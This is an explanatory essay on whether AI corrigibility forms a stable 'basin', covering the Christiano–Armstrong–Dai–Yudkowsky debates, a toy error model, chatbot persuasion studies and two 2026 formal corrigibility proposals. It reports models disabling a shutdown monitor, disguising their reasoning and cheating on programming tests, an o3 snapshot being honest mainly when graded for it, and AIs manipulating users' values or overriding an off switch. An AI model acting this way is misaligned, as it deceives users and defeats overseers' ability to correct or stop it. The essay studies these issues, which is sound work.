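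*Paul's research agenda FAQ* raises the doubt that if well-meaning assistants delegate a job down a long chain, the hundredth may have an extremely distorted idea of what the first person cared about. The FAQ answers that each assistant should also be extremely cautious about whether it is helping, and should check with its overseer when unsure. It then asks whether this just moves the problem to corrigibility, because the caution could become distorted in the same way.

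The FAQ's reply relies on two of Christiano's intuitions: that corrigibility has a simple core that is easy to teach, and that a somewhat corrigible system wants to become more corrigible. Zhu compares such a system to a person who cares about the truth, knows they have blind spots, and looks for them, which makes them better at finding more. The FAQ also reports that Christiano thought corrigibility might not be safely learnable or might not be robust, and that in either case he would feel far more pessimistic about the whole plan.

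### When do errors shrink?

A toy model can show how much depends on these intuitions. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Let the error be the distance between what the AI thinks its user wants and what the user does want, with 0 for a perfect understanding. In each round, correction removes a share *c* of the error, and new misunderstandings add an amount *d*:

next error = (1 − *c*) × error + *d*

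If *c* is 0.3 and *d* is 0.03, an error of 0.1 loses 0.03 and gains 0.03 each round, so it stays the same. Larger errors shrink toward 0.1 and smaller ones grow toward it. Even in this good case, the AI never understands its user perfectly. If *c* is 0, the error grows by 0.03 each round without limit.

Correction might also work only while the error is fairly small, since a badly mistaken AI may interpret a correction as a sign that the user is confused. The ability to correct might itself weaken over time, as the FAQ's question suggests.

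| How correction works | Starting error | After 1 round | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always removes 30% | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Never | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Removes 30%, but only below 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Removes 30%, but only below 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Removes 30% at first, then a tenth less each round | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.33 |

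In the last row, the error falls for four rounds and then rises, so a laboratory that watched only the first few rounds would think the method was working.

Christiano claims that *c* is above zero, doesn't fall as systems become more capable, and holds over a wide range of errors. Armstrong doubted that an AI could tell which changes reduce the error unless it already knew what the user valued. Dai objected that the user can change too, which can move the point from which the error is measured. Yudkowsky doubted that training would produce a system that started below the threshold, or that *c* would stay above zero after a large increase in intelligence.

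### The valet and the billionaire

In *The limits of corrigibility*, Armstrong tests the idea with the example of a valet. The valet's employer, an ageing billionaire, is deciding how to divide his money among his grandnephews, and asks for the family photo albums to help him choose. He won't have time to look through them all, so the valet can favour one grandnephew by putting the nicest photos of him on top. A valet who wanted to leave his employer in control would bring a representative selection, or ask what the billionaire meant to judge by and choose photos relevant to it.

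Armstrong then describes less clear cases. Suppose the billionaire says he cares only about kindness, but the valet knows that he also likes flattery and would admit it with gentle coaxing. It isn't obvious whether the valet should coax him, or what the valet should do if only a manipulative conversation would get him to admit it. The billionaire might also be going senile and want to decide as he would have in his prime, but misremember what he was like then. The valet then has to choose which version of his employer to keep in control.

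In another variation, the billionaire wants to give his money to charity and asks the valet to teach him what makes a charity good. The valet could emphasize low administrative costs, or animals, or causes close to home. Any of these would fit the billionaire's vague ideas, and each would leave him with different values.

Armstrong thought that an AI could learn to avoid threats, lies and slanted information, but that an AI able to talk anyone into anything in an hour's pleasant conversation wouldn't need them. He concluded that manipulation has to be defined by its outcome, by comparing what a person ends up wanting with what they ought to have ended up wanting. Working out what they ought to want means solving most of the problem of human values, and an AI that had solved it could act on the answer directly. Armstrong did allow that the AI might need only a range of acceptable outcomes.

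Christiano replied in the comments that we can look at what the AI is trying to achieve, as well as its methods and outcomes. If someone asked him whether he wanted his AI to try to change his values without his knowledge, he would say no, however pleasant the conversation. So he can ask the AI what it is trying to do. If it says it wants him to believe X, he can object, and it will stop. If it lies, he can ask related questions until its answers conflict. He thought an AI that passed this questioning must be either honest or maintaining an elaborate web of lies, with no middle ground.

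Shah similarly argued that the AI in the charity case is corrigible if it steers the billionaire toward administrative costs because it has noticed that he is frugal, but not if it does so because those costs make charities easier for it to assess. Ideally, it would list the approaches that might convince him and ask which of them he would endorse.

Armstrong thought this was a better version of corrigibility than any he had seen, but he wasn't satisfied, because truthful answers can easily mislead. If someone asked the AI what it was trying to achieve, it could truthfully say that it was helping the billionaire write his will as well as he could. Shah's two motives also lead to the same advice, so telling them apart requires evidence about motives. The late snapshot of o3 kept its promises mostly when it thought a grader rewarded honesty.

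People seem to benefit from a straight answer. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment on 60 British policy issues. Before the conversation, some participants saw a card disclosing the chatbot's intent to persuade them and its exact instructions. The card reduced persuasion by an estimated 2 points or more on every issue. But the researchers wrote the card, so the experiment doesn't show that a chatbot would give the same information if asked. And the card could help because there was a persuasive intent to disclose.

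### A user who changes along with the AI

Dai's reply to Christiano described an AI that sincerely tells him that, by its best understanding of moral philosophy, he probably ought to value X, and offers to go through the arguments for and against. But the AI gives some kinds of argument too much weight, and its efforts to make the arguments easy to understand also make them very convincing. Christiano can ask as many questions as he likes, get honest answers to all of them, and still end up with a wrong belief about X.

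This raises the question of whether the AI should defer to the user as he was before the conversation or as he is now. If it defers to the earlier user, there is no basin of attraction, because nothing pushes the AI back toward his old beliefs once he has given them up. If it defers to the current user, there may be a basin, but it moves, and the AI can influence where it goes. Christiano said he definitely meant the current user.

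The toy model shows why that might be less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose the user's wants move 0.02 a round toward the AI's mistaken picture of them. The next error is now 0.7 × error + 0.03 − 0.02, which settles at 0.033 instead of 0.1. Anyone who compared the AI's picture only with the user's current wants would conclude that the AI understands its user three times as well as before. But after fifty rounds the user's wants are 1.0 away from where they started, ten times the original error, and the AI's picture has moved with them.

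Armstrong suggested partial safeguards, such as making an AI indifferent to certain kinds of influence, but thought they could at best turn manipulation from a directed process into a random walk. That would help a lot in the toy model, where fifty steps of 0.02 in random directions typically end about 0.14 from the start.

Some changes of mind are justified, though. Someone who learns that a charity wastes its money should stop wanting to give to it. Christiano wanted the AI to influence the user's values only in the way the user wants, so that the user is no worse off than if they had reflected without it. He expected a corrigible AI to be careful about irreversible commitments, but he didn't hope it could eliminate moral error.

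Dai worried that small errors about *how* people want their values to change could grow into large ones. Many people have only a vague idea of this, so the AI's own tendencies would determine the rest. Dai asked only that the adviser be as competent at moral philosophy as at science and persuasion, not that it be infallible.

Christiano agreed that corrigibility doesn't solve these problems and that they were worth listing separately, but he ranked them well below alignment. He thought it plausible that changes in work, schooling, family ties and religion over the last few centuries had done more than AI will to alter people's values in ways they wouldn't endorse. The FAQ gives a starker example, in which an assistant accidentally persuades its user to become a suicide bomber while thinking only in ways the user approves of. Zhu called this potentially severe, but argued that a very capable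 human assistant could have the same effect, and that more rational people are harder to lead so far astray.

### How far AI moves people's opinions

The drift of 0.02 was invented, but experiments give some idea of how strongly a chatbot can influence people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader. The strongest human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. In text conversations about British policy, the debaters raised people's agreement with a position by 8.3 percentage points more than a chat about something unrelated did. The AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who were initially opposed, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up in favour,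 compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its advantage over debaters who had practised against it disappeared. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI wins mainly by supplying more information faster. This is uncomfortably close to Dai's example, in which a clear, detailed argument is convincing without any trickery. The AI also influenced behaviour. It was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

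The AI's only task in these conversations was to persuade people, so the results are more relevant to the adviser Dai described than to Armstrong's valet, who influences his employer while fetching photo albums. Nudges like the valet's may have less effect than a full argument because they contain less information, but they are also harder to notice and object to.

In the contest with the debaters, the median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and people rated their agreement again afterward. That doesn't show what happens to people's values when they consult the same adviser about everything for ten years.

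### What people want now and what they would want on reflection

The basin argument also depends on which of the user's wants the AI tries to satisfy. Christiano's agents serve short-term preferences, including the wish to stay in control, and in 2019 Dai questioned what he meant by "short-term". People make strategic mistakes, and an AI that respects those mistakes will do worse than one that understands its user's long-term goals and plans for them. The more deferential AI may also lose out to unaligned AI systems that plan for their own long-term goals.

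Christiano said that he meant something more like acquiring flexible influence that the user can later use to get what they want, not wishes like starting a car company because car companies sound profitable. Dai pointed out that Christiano's earlier examples had been much narrower, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. Dai suspected that Christiano was relying on narrow preferences when arguing that the design was safe, and on broad ones when arguing that it could compete.

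Christiano answered that corrigibility concerns "short-term preferences-on-reflection", meaning roughly what users would want about the near future if they could think it through properly. The narrow examples described designs for training each new system from a more capable one, and weren't meant to limit what the final system could do. He also had good reason to include reflection, because users often can't tell whether they are in control. An AI that kept them in control only as far as they could tell might leave them with no actual control.

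The clarification left others confused. One participant listed six things that "short" and "long" might mean, and Christiano replied that he meant two of them: the preferences were about the near future, and the AI was to judge its next action instead of pursuing a distant goal. Another wondered whether such an AI would conclude that people want junk food, because they like the taste and avoid it only for long-term reasons. Christiano said that people's preferences about the near future already take later consequences into account.

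Dai then noticed a conflict with the original meaning of corrigibility. Researchers at MIRI had defined a corrigible system as one that cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down. But an AI that serves a user's preferences on reflection would act against the user's attempt to turn it off if it thought that, on reflection, the user would want it to keep running.

Little would go wrong if the AI judged this well. But people need an off switch most when an AI has misunderstood them, and the same misunderstanding would affect its prediction of what they want on reflection. An AI that is badly wrong about its user is therefore more likely to be wrong about whether to obey the switch. This is one way correction could work for small errors and fail for large ones, as in the fourth row of the table.

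Christiano replied that being corrigible differs from satisfying preferences on reflection. An agent that does the latter will be corrigible if its user would, on reflection, want it to be. He added that people might want to enforce corrigibility in every case as a safeguard, even where they wouldn't choose it on reflection.

Dai answered that in that case it isn't enough for corrigibility to be easy to learn. The AI must also learn the right way to work out what a person would want after reflection, and apply it to the right person, starting from an accurate model of their mind. Otherwise, it could correctly learn that the user wants an obedient AI today but wrongly conclude that they would change their mind after reflection. Christiano agreed that the AI still has to be trying to do the right thing, although nobody has clearly defined that, and said that failing to meet this condition seemed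 the main way to fail.

This brings back part of the interpretation problem. The programmers who wanted a machine to fetch coffee couldn't settle how much reflection to allow or what facts the reflection should start from. Christiano's AI needs answers to the same questions, though they don't have to be written down, and they may not have to be exact if the AI stays open to correction. But enforced obedience and deference to reflection sometimes require different actions, so someone has to decide which takes priority.

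### Believing that 51 is prime

Yudkowsky's objection would apply even if everyone agreed on what corrigibility meant. He thought corrigibility probably had a core simpler than the whole of human values, but that training on human judgments would be very unlikely to find it, because he saw deference as an "unusually anti-natural shape for cognition".

Yudkowsky's comparison was a superintelligence that believes 51 is prime, although 51 is 3 × 17. Such a mind would have to keep this belief even when it arranged 51 chairs in three equal rows, accept any losses the belief caused, and never learn to work around it, while reasoning well about everything else. He thought that such a mind could exist, and even that it could have a fairly simple description. But training a system on what people think would follow if 51 were prime would be unlikely to produce one. Everything else the system learned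 about numbers would conflict with the belief, and a more intelligent system would have more ways to notice the conflict.

He thought deference was like this because almost any detailed way of thinking about what to do ends in not deferring. He asked readers to imagine obeying aliens who eat babies. A person of ordinary intelligence might manage it after a strict enough upbringing. But suppose that person became far more intelligent, understood exactly how the aliens thought, and began to rewrite their own mind. The person would still reason for themselves, and their conclusions wouldn't favour the aliens, however much the person had learned to respect them.

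Christiano had answered a version of this in *Corrigibility*. Yudkowsky had argued that people shouldn't rely on a principle of deference unless it was simple enough for them to write down and check. He warned that an AI might seem corrigible while it was less capable than a person, then reconsider the principle once it was more intelligent, with extreme results. Christiano expected corrigibility to be part of how an AI reasoned rather than a separate principle that it could reconsider. He thought there was about a 50% chance that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that people can state in advance and that helps them analyse AI systems. He also granted that learned corrigibility can't be the only protection against failures in unfamiliar situations.

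In *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (2019), Evan Hubinger offered a different reason to think deference might be natural. He points out that an agent that trusts someone else's beliefs about a subject more than its own would want that person to correct even its starting assumptions. An AI that regards people as the better authority on their own short-term preferences should therefore want its picture of those preferences corrected. A habit of looking for one's own biases is useful for many tasks, so training should tend to produce it.

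This is a good reply to part of Yudkowsky's argument. It explains why an AI would defer to people about *what they want*, a question of fact on which they often know more, but not why the AI would keep caring about the answer. The person in Yudkowsky's example understands the aliens perfectly and has no further use for their opinion. An AI that aims to give people what they want will correct its own errors, as Christiano said, but it has to have that aim first. The reply is also weaker once the AI can predict people better than they can describe themselves.

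### A goal that accepts updates

Two recent proposals try to guarantee corrigibility mathematically instead of hoping that an AI will learn it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026, accepted at ICML) describes how to turn almost any goal into a version that gives the AI no reason to resist being changed.

In the example, an AI has to reach a target but must first cross a tile that sometimes triggers a request to shut down. A button elsewhere disables the tile. By default, the AI heads for the target and ignores the request. If its designers punish it for ignoring requests, it makes a detour to push the button. If they reward it for shutting down, it tries to trigger requests.

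Hudson's method works as follows:

1. The designers give the AI a way to refuse any update at no cost. It then has no reason to spend effort on pushing buttons or hiding its behaviour.
2. For each action, the AI predicts how well the original goal would turn out if it took that action and refused all updates.
3. It receives this prediction as its reward when it chooses the action, whether or not it refuses updates, and nothing for what happens later.
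4. It gets a small bonus for accepting updates.

Suppose that reaching the target is worth 10, the detour costs 1, and the tile requests a shutdown half of the time. With a bonus of 0.1, the AI's options compare like this:

| Action | Value under the original goal | Value under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the target, refuse updates | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight to the target, accept updates | 5 | 10.1 |
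| Push the button first, refuse updates | 9 | 9 |
| Push the button first, accept updates | 9 | 9.1 |

Under the new goal, the AI does best by going straight to the target and shutting down if asked. Hudson proves that, under certain conditions, this goal does not reduce performance as long as nobody requests an update. Another theorem shows that if the AI has a rich enough choice of actions, any goal that also lets people interrupt an action partway through must reward the action itself rather than its results. An AI that cares directly about results will have some reason to prefer actions that people are less likely, or more likely, to interrupt. The theorem supports both Yudkowsky's view that deference doesn't fit ordinary goal-directed thinking and Christiano's preference for agents that judge their next action.

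Hudson tested the idea on three language models by describing the new goal in their instructions. Hudson gave the models programming tests that they could pass only by cheating, and information that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When they learned that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73 per cent of the time. With the new goal, this fell to 1 per cent, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17 per cent to almost none. But they still cheated 92 per cent of the time, slightly more than without it.

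So an AI can accept correction without repairing its own mistakes. The models had the wrong goal, passing the tests by any means, and kept pursuing it openly until somebody stopped them. In Christiano's account the AI notices that it may have misunderstood and asks, but in the toy model all the correction has to come from people. They have to see the fault, know the right goal and send the update in time. Designers also have to specify the original goal, which channels updates may arrive through, and who may use those channels. To make the AI pass these properties on to any agents it creates, designers have to specify which of its actions create agents that lack them.

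The method has another gap that matters for Armstrong's valet. It discourages the AI from preventing updates when doing so means giving something up. Hudson notes that it doesn't strictly discourage prevention when the AI gives up nothing, and recommends ensuring that the AI has to give up at least a little to disrupt a channel. That is easy for a button on the other side of a room. But an AI that has to write the user a report anyway gives up nothing extra by wording it reassuringly, and a reassured user won't ask for a change.

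### Five goals in order of priority

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, February 2026) uses the definition of corrigibility from MIRI's 2015 paper. Under that definition, an agent must shut down when asked, neither prevent nor cause its own shutdown, build only successors that do the same, and otherwise pursue its task. Nayebi proves that no single reward, summed over time, can secure all of this in every environment where the agent can switch itself off, tamper with its reward, or earn reward from a catastrophe. This is a problem for training that combines everything people care about into one score.

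The alternative is to score five things separately. In order of priority, the agent should wait for a human's approval before acting, keep the off switch working, say only what is true, avoid irreversible effects, and do its task well. The weights are set so that gains on the lower priorities can't make up for a loss on the top one. For example, suppose the weights are 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1, and the task score ranges from −1 to 1. Acting without approval changes the first score from 1 to −1, which lowers the total by 68 points. The agent waits because the most it could gain in exchange from the scores for truth, avoiding irreversible effects and the task is 44 + 21 + 2, or 67.

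Nayebi also shows that if the agent has learned its scores imperfectly, the chance of a violation in a single decision rises at most in proportion to the errors. This differs from the robustness Christiano described, because nothing in the design makes the errors smaller.

For this to work, the designers have to supply a rule for which statements count as true in which situations, and a list of things the agent's actions should leave unchanged, such as whether people can still reach the off switch. Nayebi relies on that list to block statements that are true but misleading. The list would have to include something about the billionaire's opinion of his grandnephews to protect him from a valet who shows him only flattering photos. But the billionaire asked for the photos in order to form an opinion, so the designers would have to say which changes to that opinion were acceptable, as Armstrong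 predicted.

Nayebi proves that an agent can meet the definition of corrigibility and still do more harm than good, because it will carry out a harmful task if the human approves. The proof that this design benefits people, at least when the agent has learned its scores exactly, also assumes that shutting the agent down is safe to begin with. It further assumes that the human turns the agent off whenever stopping would be better than letting it act, given what they have seen and what the agent has told them. A sensible supervisor of a small warehouse robot might come close to meeting this second assumption. The assumption is much stronger for an adviser that can out-argue a world champion debater, because most of what the human knows may come from the adviser.
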